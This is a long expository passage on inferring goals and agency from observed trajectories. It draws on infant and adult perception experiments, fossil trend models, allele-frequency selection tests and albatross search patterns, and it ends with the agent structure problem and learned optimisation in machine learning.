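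The argument about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same route. An experimenter could eliminate some of them by replacing the cheese with bread, or by making it impossible to eat until the next day. But each remaining goal can be divided further, and no finite series of experiments would exhaust the list.

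Another example is two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about it in turn. The usual diagrams for a single agent can't represent this. Methods from game theory can, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle but a weaker argument against objectivity, since the weather is also very hard to calculate and doesn't depend on the observer.

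Many researchers who measure agency would accept that the answer is relative. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and the probability it produces subjective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments such as where to draw the system's boundary. But a relative measurement can still be right or wrong, which is the best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard. If a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, anyone who chooses the track and gets 50 has made a mistake. Likewise, everyone who adopts the same goals, devices and priors should calculate the same probability for the ten steps to the balloon.

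Evidence can also overcome some differences in observers' initial beliefs. Suppose someone initially thought the circling triangle was 1,000 times as likely to be an agent as a device. After 25 steps, they would still favour a device by more than 250,000 to 1, provided they used the same lists of agents and devices.

The lists matter more. If the observer added a fifth goal, "keep going round this loop", with only one correct move at each step, the agents' score would improve from 37.5 nats to about 4.9. The odds would then be about 500,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. This advantage could disappear if the observer thought of the goal only after seeing the route, as with the coins rigged to produce one irregular sequence. It would remain if they already knew that someone used the triangle as a guard. The observer can also check which explanation better predicts what the triangle does next,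 for instance when a wall blocks part of the loop.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using these measures as tools in suitable settings, as long as researchers state their assumptions. As an alternative, they propose watching systems interact in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence without attributing goals to them. That would avoid some disputes about what a mouse wants, although the observer would still have to decide what the mouse was persisting in. How finely to describe the goal depends on what the observer needs to predict. An observer predicting only whether the mouse will return to the cheese tomorrow may not need to distinguish hunger from a taste for cheese, but one who plans to put out bread instead does.

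## How people recognise pursuit from motion

People judge whether something is pursuing a goal without listing possible agents and devices or calculating probabilities. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, and most described the shapes as characters with intentions. This impression is hard to suppress. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, cite later work in which adults still had the impression after experimenters told them not to interpret the shapes as having minds. Such films contain many cues, so later experiments used simpler displays to find out which features of the motion matter.

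### The same ending by two routes

A 1995 experiment with infants gives a clear example of a trajectory carrying information that the final state lacks. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed infants an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle and tested them with two films. In one, the small circle made the same jump, though nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. Both films end with the circles touching and no rectangle, so nobody could tell them apart by the last frame alone.

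The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and infants who are tired of one thing usually look longer at something new. Gergely and colleagues argue that the infants expected the circle to take the most efficient route available, so the pointless jump seemed stranger than the straight path. A second group of infants, who had watched the circle jump from the start with nothing in its way, did not look longer at the jump in the test. This suggests that the first group was not simply drawn to jumping.

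*Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) describes a controversy over whether infants look longer at an event because it violates their expectations or only because they prefer the sight of it. The second group's results answer the simplest version of this worry, but infants in the first group might still have learned that jumps and rectangles go together, and then noticed when one appeared without the other. An experimenter could check this by leaving the rectangle in place and cutting a hole in it that the circle could pass through. The jump would still appear with a rectangle but would no longer be the efficient route.

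Other experiments have found the basic pattern. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite six publications from 1995 to 2013 as evidence that infants expect the direct path once the obstacle has gone. Gergely or his colleague Gergely Csibra is an author of four of them, and Spelke is an author of a fifth, so the six are not fully independent evidence. The age at which infants first show the pattern is also uncertain. With the early animations, nine-month-olds showed it and six-month-olds did not, while Liu and Spelke describe the expectation as emerging early.

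The infants may not have been attributing a mind to the circle. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) proposes that one-year-olds explain an action by its result, as in "the chicken crossed the road to get to the other side", and later build on this to explain actions by mental states, as in "it wanted to be on the other side". The title of the 1995 paper implies a stronger claim, since Dennett's intentional stance involves attributing beliefs and desires, and the looking times can't show that infants do this.

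Infants also seem to attribute goals without seeing a face or a body. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) argues that they apply a principle of rational action to anything it fits, without first recognising it as a person or an animal. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* proposes two cues that lead infants as young as six months to apply the principle: the action varies but reaches the same end, and it has a noticeable effect. On this view, earlier experiments with unfamiliar actions failed to find goal attribution because these cues were absent. The first cue is close to what Nagel called plasticity, and it has the same weakness, which is that things without goals can also show it. A stream bends around a boulder, starts to turn before reaching it, and runs straight if someone removes it. An observer using the infants' principle would predict all of this correctly,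 although the water has no goal.

### Wolves and sheep

Chasing is a harder case because the target moves too. In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl used displays of moving discs in which a "wolf" disc pursued a "sheep" disc while the rest wandered. Viewers had to say whether the display contained a chase. Some displays must contain no chase, because otherwise a viewer who always answered yes would get a perfect score.

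The main variable was what Gao, Newman and Scholl called chasing subtlety. This is how far the wolf deviates from a direct, "heat-seeking" path, as defined in *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, a conference abstract on a newer experiment that also varies it. With a subtlety of 30°, the wolf may head up to 30° to either side of the sheep. Viewers detect the chase less well as subtlety increases.

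Deviating from a direct path slows the wolf's approach much less than one might expect. If the wolf is equally likely to move in any direction within the angular limit and the sheep is some distance away, the average share of its movement that carries it towards the sheep is sin θ ÷ θ, where θ is the limit in radians.

| Greatest deviation to either side | Average share of movement towards the sheep |
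|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 95% |
| 60° | 83% |
| 90° | 64% |
| 120° | 41% |
| 180° | 0% |

A wolf that deviates by up to 90° from the direct path still closes in on a stationary sheep at nearly two-thirds of its full speed. Gao, Newman and Scholl distinguished chasing that people see readily from "stalking", real pursuit that is too indirect for people to see. People may therefore report no chase even when the pursuit is effective.

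Even an obvious chase takes time to find. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared looking for a chase with looking for objects of the same colour. Each object added to the display increased the search time about twice as much when people were looking for the chase. The paper concluded that a chase doesn't stand out at once, and that people have to search through the objects a few at a time.

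Comparing objects with one another can also produce false detections. Suppose every disc repeatedly picks a new direction at random. The chance that it heads within 30° of one particular other disc is 1 in 6, and the chance of this happening three times running is 1 in 216. Five discs make 20 possible pairs of wolf and sheep, so on average 0.09 pairs will look like a chase for three moves. Ten discs make 90 pairs, which raises the average to 0.42. Over six moves, the average for ten discs falls to 0.002. A viewer who decides after three moves in a crowded display will often be wrong, but watching the same discs for longer removes nearly all of these coincidences.

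A longer look helps less if the viewer is watching for the wrong kind of pursuit. Ji, Ward and Green (2023) point out in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* that the heat-seeking wolf follows a simple, stereotyped computer rule, and they tested several other ways of chasing. A wolf that can predict the sheep's path should aim ahead of the sheep. If the sheep crosses in front at a right angle, at 80% of the wolf's speed, the best heading is 53° away from the sheep. This looks like poor chasing by the measure of subtlety, although it catches the sheep sooner. Its signature is that the direction from wolf to sheep stays constant while the distance shrinks, but two ships about to collide by accident show the same pattern.

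### Working out where something is going

Baker and colleagues studied how adults infer a goal from the steps of a path. They showed 16 people animations of a small circle moving through a room, on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, with A in the top right corner and B in the bottom right. A wall rose from the bottom edge, with a gap in some rooms. The animation paused at chosen points, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

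The gap had a similar effect to removing the rectangle for the infants. When the wall was solid, a circle going round it could have been heading for either A or B, and viewers rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, viewers took the same path as evidence against B, because a circle heading for B would have taken the route through the gap.

Baker and colleagues propose that people make such judgements by "inverse planning". An observer works out how a sensible agent would move towards each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movement. In their model, each step carries a penalty that depends on its length, and waiting carries a penalty too. The agent usually takes the route with the smallest total penalty but sometimes makes a worse move, with a probability that depends on a number β, as in the MEG measure.

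For example, suppose the circle can go round the wall or through the gap. The way round is half a step shorter if the goal is A and half a step longer if it is B. With β equal to 2, an agent heading for A goes round with probability 0.73, and one heading for B does so with probability 0.27. If A and B were equally likely at first, seeing the circle go round raises the probability that the goal is A to 0.73.

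Baker and colleagues compared four versions of what a viewer might assume about goals:

- the fixed-goal model, in which the agent has one goal throughout;
- the changing-goal model, in which it may switch goals after any step;
- the subgoal model, in which it may visit another place on the way;
- the last-move rule, in which the goal is probably whatever the circle has just moved towards.

The changing-goal model gradually discounts old evidence. If the agent has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a new goal at random after each step, the 0.73 probability for A falls to 0.67 before the next step. If it picks a new goal after every step, the probability falls to 0.5, so only the latest move counts, which is the last-move rule.

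The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings in three experiments. (Baker and colleagues tested the models on data not used to fit them, so that a more flexible model would not win automatically.)

| Model | Goal at each pause | Earlier goal, judged after seeing the full path | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
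| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the last-move rule did almost as well as the best model, because most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal. The models differed mainly at two steps in the rooms with a gap, and only the changing-goal model matched viewers at both. At the tenth step, after a circle had gone round the wall, its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered the detour. The last-move rule gave the two nearly equal ratings, while the other three models matched the viewers. If the circle then turned clearly towards B at the eleventh step, viewers changed their minds at once. The ratings from the changing-goal model and the last-move rule also switched to B, but those from the subgoal model shifted only slightly, and the fixed-goal model still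 rated A more likely.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the full path and then said which goal the circle had been pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they had to give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers changed from point to point.

In the third experiment, 23 people watched a circle take up to four routes to one goal, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The subgoal model matched their judgements much better than the fixed-goal and changing-goal models. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model represented each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes later. People inferred a hidden stop when the circle went well out of its way, and they became surer when it passed through the same place from different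 starting points. A single detour might be an accident, but repeated detours through one square are hard to explain unless the square matters.

No model was best in all three experiments, which Baker and colleagues call a puzzle. People may choose among kinds of goal according to the task, but a theory that allows this must also explain how they choose. The approach extends beyond the mazes. The same team's earlier model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), qualitatively accounts for some of the inferences infants make, and Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) apply inverse planning to pairs of agents, one of which may be chasing or fleeing from the other.

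### Seeing a pursuer that isn't there

The correlations measure how closely the models match people's judgments, not how often those judgments are correct. In the mazes, no judgment could be correct, because the circle had no goal and the experimenters had chosen each destination and laid out the path to it. They had also told the viewers that the circle was an intelligent alien, so the ratings concern which goal an agent has, after the viewer has accepted that there is an agent. To address whether something is an agent at all, Baker and colleagues suggest adding explanations for inanimate objects and for animals that act without intentions, an approach similar to the comparison of agents and devices.

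Without those alternatives, the cues that people use to recognise pursuit also fit a lot of ordinary physical motion. A trailer follows a car round every bend, and a charged bead heads straight for another of opposite charge, which gives it a subtlety of zero. People also miss purposeful motion. Almost nobody realised that the volunteer with the rubber band was keeping a knot over a dot.

How far to trust an impression of chasing also depends on how common chases are. Suppose a viewer reports a chase in 90% of the displays that contain one and in 10% of those that don't. In an experiment where half the displays contain a chase, 90% of the viewer's reports of a chase are correct. If the viewer responds at the same rates to scenes of which only 1 in 100 contains a chase, about 8% of those reports are correct.

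The impression depends partly on the viewer. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing the supernatural* that people's perception of animacy from moving shapes is related to their spiritual experiences. This doesn't show which viewers are more accurate, but if two people disagree about what caused the motion in the same film, at least one of them is wrong.

Even a perfect viewer could not tell from a film whether the wolf is really pursuing the sheep. A computer can steer the wolf by the sheep's current position, record both paths, and replay them later. The two displays are identical, but in the replay the sheep has no effect on the wolf. To tell them apart, someone has to move the sheep. A wolf that was really pursuing would turn after it, while a replayed wolf would keep to its recorded path. Gao, Newman and Scholl let people control the sheep in one of their tasks, where the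 aim was to avoid getting caught.

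## Natural records: selection and search against drift

Researchers cannot experiment on past events, such as the evolution of a trilobite or an albatross's search for fish thirty years ago, but they can ask whether undirected change would have produced the record. To do this, they need a null model, an explicit description of what the record would look like if nothing had pushed it in a consistent direction. Palaeontologists, geneticists and ecologists have all built such models.

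### How far chance can carry a lineage

Suppose that the shells in the lowest layer of a cliff average 20 mm in length, and those in the top layer 30 mm. A random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down whatever came before, could produce this difference, though someone who saw only those two layers would probably conclude that natural selection had favoured larger shells. Because the steps of a random walk partly cancel, the typical distance from the start after n steps of size s is s√n rather than sn. If the average shell length rose or fell at random by 0.1 mm each century, the typical net change would be 1 mm after 10,000 years and 10 mm after a million.

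Random walks can look steady, too. In UC Santa Cruz's *Evolutionary trends exercise*, students flip a coin ten times and keep a running score, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. About a third of such runs end at least four points from zero. In about a quarter, the score never returns to zero after the first flip, so its graph could easily be mistaken for a trend.

Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, traces this way of thinking to a group that included David Raup and Stephen Jay Gould, who published random models of evolution in 1973. Raup proposed the random walk as a null model for long-term trends in 1977. Ten years later, Fred Bookstein treated a trait that moves improbably far for a random walk as a sign of directional selection, and one that moves improbably little as a sign that selection is holding it in place.

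In this null model, Raup's group included selection in every generation but let its direction vary at random over longer periods. If the best shell size wandered randomly as the climate changed, and the shells followed it closely, their record would be a random walk even though selection had caused every step. The chemical reactor would leave a similar record if someone kept resetting its target at random. So a random walk is evidence against a consistent direction, but not against an optimiser.

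### Three models of fossil change

For decades, palaeontologists disagreed about whether species usually change gradually or stay much the same between short bursts of change. They sometimes read the same fossils in opposite ways. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, replaced the verbal descriptions with three statistical models:

- in directional change, the steps vary around an average that isn't zero;
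- in a random walk, they vary around zero;
- in stasis, the trait itself varies around a fixed value.

Hunt found the version of each model that made the observed series most probable. Since an extra adjustable number makes a model easier to fit, he compared them with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2K − 2 ln L,

where K is the number of adjustable numbers and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version. The lowest score wins, after a correction for short series. Hunt's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, give the results for 251 series from 53 lineages, which ranged from plankton to mammals.

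| Model | Adjustable numbers | Share of series it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Directional change | 2 | 5% |
| Random walk | 1 | 49% |
| Stasis | 2 | 46% |

A conference abstract on the survey, *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, gives the directional share as under 10% and calls even that "almost certainly an overestimate due to investigator bias", presumably because researchers prefer to measure lineages that seem to be changing.

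Chance could also account for much of the 5%. With 10 to 20 equally spaced and exactly measured steps, the directional model scores better than the random-walk model in about 10% to 13% of true random walks, even after the correction for short series. If every series that didn't show stasis was a random walk, 5% to 7% of the total would look directional. This calculation is rough because real fossil series have uneven gaps and measurement errors, but it means that a directional label is weak evidence that any one of those dozen or so series was directional.

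Larger surveys found similar results. Hunt and two colleagues fitted models to 709 series in 2015, and Kjetil Voje did the same for 450 series in 2016, with some overlap. Directional change fitted best in 9% of series in the 2015 survey and 12% in the 2016 survey, while stasis fitted best in 38% and 34%. Most of the rest were random walks or, in the 2015 survey, more complex patterns such as two periods of stasis with a jump between them.

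A single fossil record is often not enough to determine how a trait changed. One team described the number of rings on the tail of the trilobite *Flexicalymene* as changing in pulses, while a later author cited the same data as an example of gradual change. When Hunt compared the models, a single sudden jump received 51% of the support, a random walk 38% and directional change 12%. Stasis received almost none, so the number of rings had changed, but the data were not enough to settle how.

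*Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, points out that even a persistent push can be hard to detect in a short series. Suppose the average step is a tenth of the steps' standard deviation. About 46% of the steps then go against the trend. The accumulated trend equals the typical random displacement only after 100 steps, and is twice as large after 400, so an observer with 20 samples could easily miss it.

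Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that realistic measurement errors make the variance of the steps extremely difficult to estimate, so researchers may over- or underestimate directional change. Gaps in the rock also distort the timing of samples. In the simulations in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, the time between neighbouring samples ranges from less than a thousand years to more than half a million.

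### Selection that slows down

Researchers had expected selection to produce directional change, so its rarity was puzzling. Hunt's best test case was a lineage of sticklebacks, small fish whose fossils lie in the yearly layers of an ancient lake bed. About 5,000 specimens, grouped into intervals of 250 years, show the fish losing much of their armour. Independent evidence indicated that selection had favoured the loss, but many tests had failed to detect directional change.

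Hunt argued that those tests were designed to detect the wrong pattern. A population that is suddenly far from the best value for a trait should change quickly at first, then more and more slowly as it approaches that value. The trait follows the same curve as the cooling tea, with random drift added. When Hunt compared a model of this kind with a random walk, it received over 99% of the support. The selection it implied was weak, with fitness differences of a few per cent at most. In a record with coarser layers, the whole episode would have looked like a sudden jump.

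The sticklebacks show that a test can miss selection if its model of selection is too simple. As with the tea, the curve alone would be weak evidence, but biologists had other reasons to expect selection against armour.

### Spreading away from a limit

A group of species can show a trend that no single lineage has. Suppose a group began with one tiny species and its living members range from tiny to enormous. Large size may have been an advantage, but the living species alone don't establish that. In 1994, Daniel McShea, who later helped to develop the measures of persistence and plasticity, proposed a distinction between driven and passive trends that allows for another explanation. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introductory review, describes a trend as driven if the forces on the lineages mostly act in the same direction, and passive if they act in different directions.

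A lower limit on size is enough to produce a passive trend. In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start at the smallest possible size, counted as zero. At each step, each lineage grows or shrinks by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only grow. After 100 steps the average size is about 8, although nothing favours large size away from the limit. About 80 lineages are at zero.

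McShea's test of the minimum checks whether the smallest size rises over time, as it should in a driven trend, or stays near the limit, as in a passive one. If each step went up 70% of the time, the average after 100 steps would be about 40 steps above the limit, and the smallest of the 1,000 lineages would probably be around 10 above it. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates the test with clear cases, but a weaker push might not move the minimum. If steps went up 60% of the time, the average would rise to about 20, but a handful of lineages would probably remain within three steps of the limit.

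Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. The ancestors must be well above the limit, because the descendants of a species at the limit can hardly be smaller. In the passive example, a species of size 20 is equally likely to have a smaller or a larger descendant at the next step. With the weaker push, 60% of descendants would be larger. This test can therefore detect a push that the minimum doesn't reveal, if the fossil record shows which species descended from which.

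The answer may also change with scale. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a hypothetical group whose sizes spread passively overall, even though selection increases size in some branches and decreases it in others. Mix criticises McShea's terms for naming causes straight away, and prefers to ask first whether a change is too large to be sampling error, and then whether it is too large for a random walk. If the change passes both tests, its size measures the strength of the evidence for selection, not the strength of the selection.

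### Genes in a single sample

Geneticists face a similar problem with alleles, the alternative versions of a stretch of DNA. An allele can become more common because it helps its carriers survive and reproduce. It can also spread by genetic drift, because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. Drift is stronger in small populations.

An allele's frequency in a population today, say 62%, doesn't show whether it has been rising, falling or staying the same. Tests that use a single present-day sample therefore look for other traces. When a helpful allele spreads quickly, the DNA on either side of it spreads too, which reduces variation in that region. *Applications in the search for genomic selection signatures in fish* describes tests of whether a sample contains more rare or more common alleles than expected under a null model without selection. But a change in population size or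 the division of a population into groups can also cause a departure from that model.

A population's history can sometimes be estimated from a present-day sample. *Dissecting human population variation in single-cell responses to SARS-CoV-2* reconstructs allele frequencies over the past 2,000 generations, or about 56,000 years, from family trees inferred from living people's DNA. These trajectories depend on the model used to infer them. Samples from different dates reduce that dependence.

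### The frequency increment test

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised a simple test for such samples. Drift moves an allele more when its frequency is near 50%, and more over longer intervals. They allow for both by dividing each change in frequency by its expected scale. If ν<sub>i</sub> is the frequency at time t<sub>i</sub>, in generations, the rescaled change is

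Y<sub>i</sub> = (ν<sub>i</sub> − ν<sub>i−1</sub>) ÷ √[2ν<sub>i−1</sub>(1 − ν<sub>i−1</sub>)(t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i−1</sub>)].

Under drift alone, these values vary around zero with a variance of 1/N, where N is the population size. Selection gives them a different average. The observer usually doesn't know N, but the scatter of the values provides an estimate, so an ordinary t-test can check whether their average is too far from zero. With L changes, their average Ȳ and their variance S² give

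t = Ȳ ÷ √(S²/L).

The table shows two invented populations in which an allele rises from 30% to 62% over 50 generations.

| Generation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in population A | 30% | 36% | 41% | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Rescaled change in A | – | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Frequency in population B | 30% | 45% | 38% | 57% | 49% | 62% |
| Rescaled change in B | – | 0.073 | −0.031 | 0.088 | −0.036 | 0.058 |

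The average rescaled change is about 0.03 in both populations. In population A, the values have a standard deviation of 0.009, so t is 7.1, and drift would produce a result at least that extreme about twice in 1,000 tries. In population B, the standard deviation is 0.059, so t is 1.1, and drift would produce a result at least that extreme about a third of the time.

The scatter in A implies a population of roughly 12,000, in which drift would typically move an allele's frequency by about 5 percentage points in 50 generations. The scatter in B implies a population of fewer than 300, in which drift would typically move it by about 30 points. Both populations start and end at the same frequencies, so a measure that used only the endpoints could not distinguish them. The trajectory is needed because its scatter shows how strong drift was.

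### When the test fails

In simulations of a population of 10,000, Feder and colleagues found that the test had substantial power when the population size multiplied by the allele's advantage was above about 10, but lost power when selection was very strong. A strongly favoured allele soon reaches 100%, and later samples add no information. If this happens between the first two samples, nobody can distinguish strong selection from strong drift without knowing the population size. They estimated that a series of 100 generations is best for detecting an advantage of about 3%, and a series of 1,000 generations is best for detecting one of about 0.3%.

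The test failed in other ways on real data. In one experiment, biologists bred a virus at increasing temperatures, and most of the mutations they followed were probably beneficial, but the test detected selection on only one. The frequencies came from samples of ten or fewer, and competing mutations had probably driven some of the beneficial ones back down in frequency. In yeast, the test detected two of three mutations that were probably beneficial. It gave the best results on chosen parts of each series, but choosing the part after seeing the data makes a chance success more likely.

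Feder and colleagues also tested yeast populations after 500 generations of evolution. The test detected adaptation in nearly all populations in which at least 5,000 cells survived each transfer to fresh food, but in only about 34% of those in which about 1,000 survived. The researchers conclude that only about 34% of these smaller populations had adapted. That seems too strong, because the others may have adapted too little for the test to detect.

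False alarms are also possible. An older test, which compared the fit of models with and without selection, sometimes wrongly rejected drift 50 times as often as its stated error rate. The new test is far more accurate, but Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, notes that it assumes a constant population size and no sampling noise. Nishino proposes using other parts of the genome as a reference, because a fall in population size should make all of them drift faster. Even when a test correctly detects selection, it may identify the wrong gene, because an allele can become more common by sitting beside a favoured one.

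### Thousands of years of human DNA

Geneticists can build much longer series using DNA from ancient skeletons. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years, together with 6,510 people living today. Migration can change an allele's frequency without any selection, so the team tested for a consistent trend over time that the people's ancestry could not explain. They reported 347 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, about ten times as many as earlier searches had found.

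One of their examples shows how misleading the final state can be. An allele of the gene *TYK2* that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 2% to 9% between roughly 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Its present frequency is close to its original one, so only the time series shows the rise and fall. A test for change in a single direction over the whole period could also miss it.

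In another 2024 study, Evan Irving-Pease and colleagues used more than 1,600 ancient genomes and found that selection near the gene for digesting milk began thousands of years before the appearance of the allele that lets adults digest it. If so, selection there must at first have favoured something else, which we would not suspect from the genome of a living milk drinker.

Selection is harder to detect in small wild populations because chance changes their allele frequencies quickly. *Cancer- and behavior-related genes are targeted by selection in the Tasmanian devil* compares models of drift alone with models of drift and selection in three populations. One simulation used an effective population size of 34, at which drift typically changes the frequency of an allele near 50% by about 6 percentage points in a single generation.

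### The albatrosses

Ecologists have looked for evidence of an albatross's search strategy in the lengths of its flights, because its return to the nest with food doesn't show how it searched. One candidate is a Lévy walk, in which many short steps are mixed with rare, very long ones. The probability of a step of length l is proportional to l<sup>−μ</sup>, with μ between 1 and 3. The usual alternative is an exponential distribution, in which the probability falls much faster as step length increases.

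Suppose that every flight lasts at least an hour, and that half last more than two hours. Under a power law with μ equal to 2, one flight in 100 lasts more than 100 hours. Under an exponential distribution, fewer than one in 10<sup>29</sup> do. A few very long flights can therefore be enough to tell which distribution fits better.

Lévy walks may help an animal search because they reduce returns to places it has already covered. *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research* describes a 1996 study of wandering albatrosses as the first test of this idea on wild animals. Gandhimohan Viswanathan and colleagues used leg-mounted devices to record when the birds were wet. They treated each dry period as a flight, and the durations appeared to follow a power law with an exponent μ close to 2. They connected the pattern with patchy food on the ocean surface. Later mathematical work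 showed that Lévy walks could outperform other search patterns, and the albatrosses became a leading example of an evolved, optimal search.

In 2007 Andrew Edwards and colleagues, including several researchers from the original study, reported that the longest flights had never happened. The devices had been dry because the birds were sitting on their nests. Newer, more detailed recordings showed no sign of a Lévy walk, and the frequency of long flights fell exponentially with their duration. The team also reanalysed earlier data on deer and bumblebees, using the same kind of model comparison that Hunt had used for fossils, and again found no support for a Lévy walk. The earlier studies had mostly inferred Lévy walks from a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which other distributions can also produce.

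*Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* cites later analyses as strong evidence that wandering albatrosses do perform Lévy flights after all, including when food is scarce. That would fit a search strategy, since Lévy walks should help most then. But Gautestad and Mysterud (2013), in *The Lévy flight foraging hypothesis*, warn that the effects of memory can be mistaken for a switch between strategies. An animal that returns more often to familiar feeding places can seem to have changed from a Lévy walk to an ordinary random walk.

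### Long steps without a search strategy

Even a perfect power law would not show that natural selection had shaped the search. One way to produce it is to combine birds with different habits. Suppose that each bird's flights follow an exponential distribution with its own rate λ, and that the rates also vary exponentially from bird to bird, with an average of one per hour. If each bird contributes the same number of flights, the share lasting more than l hours is

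∫ e<sup>−λ</sup> e<sup>−λl</sup> dλ = 1 ÷ (1 + l),

where the integral runs over all positive rates. About 9% of flights last more than 10 hours, and about 1% last more than 100. For long flights this is a power law with μ equal to 2, the value reported in 1996, although no bird is performing a Lévy walk.

A simple internal timer can have a similar effect. An animal could walk straight ahead while keeping the coin-flip score from the classroom exercise, and turn whenever the score returns to zero. About 8% of its straight runs would last more than 100 flips, and 0.8% more than 10,000. This is a power law with μ equal to 1.5, although the rule for turning doesn't depend on food. *Fractal reorientation clocks* (Bartumeus and Levin, 2008) studies the link between how animals change direction and the statistics of their paths.

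The layout of the food could also explain the lengths of a bird's flights. If a bird knew where every shoal was and always flew straight to the nearest one, its flight lengths would reflect the gaps between shoals. It would be foraging very efficiently, but not searching at random. Focardi, Montanaro and Pecchioli (2009), in *Adaptive Lévy Walks in Foraging Fallow Deer*, tried to separate an evolved strategy from the effects of the food supply by comparing 235 paths of deer that fed alone or in groups on the same pasture.

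In all three fields, the trajectory became useful when researchers had an explicit model of undirected change to test it against. But rejecting that model supports a directed process only if the model allowed for the other likely causes. For example, a comparison of only an exponential distribution and a Lévy walk would favour the Lévy walk for the mixed group of birds, because the exponential is wrong for the group as a whole. Analysing each bird separately would correct the mistake, as long as each bird's habits stayed the same from trip to trip.

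## What a trajectory implies about the machinery inside

Very different machinery could have produced the same record of an albatross's flights. An observer who wants to know what is inside a system therefore needs to find behaviour that only certain kinds of machinery could produce.

How much the observer has to establish depends on what counts as an optimiser. In the broad sense, an optimiser is any part responsible for the system's movement up an ordering. *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires more than this, because the system must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well, and must explicitly represent the objective used to score them. The chemical reactor's control system meets neither requirement. Its designers may have searched for a good control, but the system itself applies a fixed rule without considering alternatives, and it doesn't store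 the cost that the rule minimises.

The stricter definition is useful in machine learning, where a training process searches for a program that performs well, and that program may or may not search itself. AlphaGo's policy network picks strong moves without looking ahead, while another program might pick the same moves by comparing thousands of continuations. Only the second would be an optimiser by this definition, but their game records would be the same.

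### Does success in many environments require an agent?

One possible way round this is to require a system to succeed in so many different environments that it could not do so without the right machinery. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) addresses the question for systems that steer distant parts of the world, and according to the wiki entry *Agent structure problem*, he offered a bounty for progress on it.

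In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair tries to state the question mathematically. He provisionally defines agent structure as having three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcome of each action, and a representation of values used to select among the predicted outcomes. Altair conjectures, roughly, that anything that succeeds robustly enough in enough environments must have these parts.

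Altair divides the world into a policy, which may or may not be an agent, and its environment. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and then the environment changes. The idea is to run every policy in every environment of some large class, discard the policies that do badly, and ask what the remaining ones have in common.

The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall will always reach the exit without a map or a plan. Including mazes with loops would rule out some of these policies, because one that started beside an isolated block of wall would circle it forever.

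But even a very varied class of environments would not rule out lookup tables. For any successful policy, a table could list every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy would take after each one. The table would contain no model, plan or values, but it would behave identically in every environment, so no trajectory, however long, could show whether the table or the original policy produced it.

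Altair's main remedy is to limit the policy's description length, because tables grow extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations at each step, a table for 30 steps needs about two billion rows, and one for 300 steps needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A much shorter program might compute the same actions as needed, and the limit would allow this program while excluding the table. Because a ten-line program has limited abilities, Altair sets the limit no lower than the length of an ideal agent.

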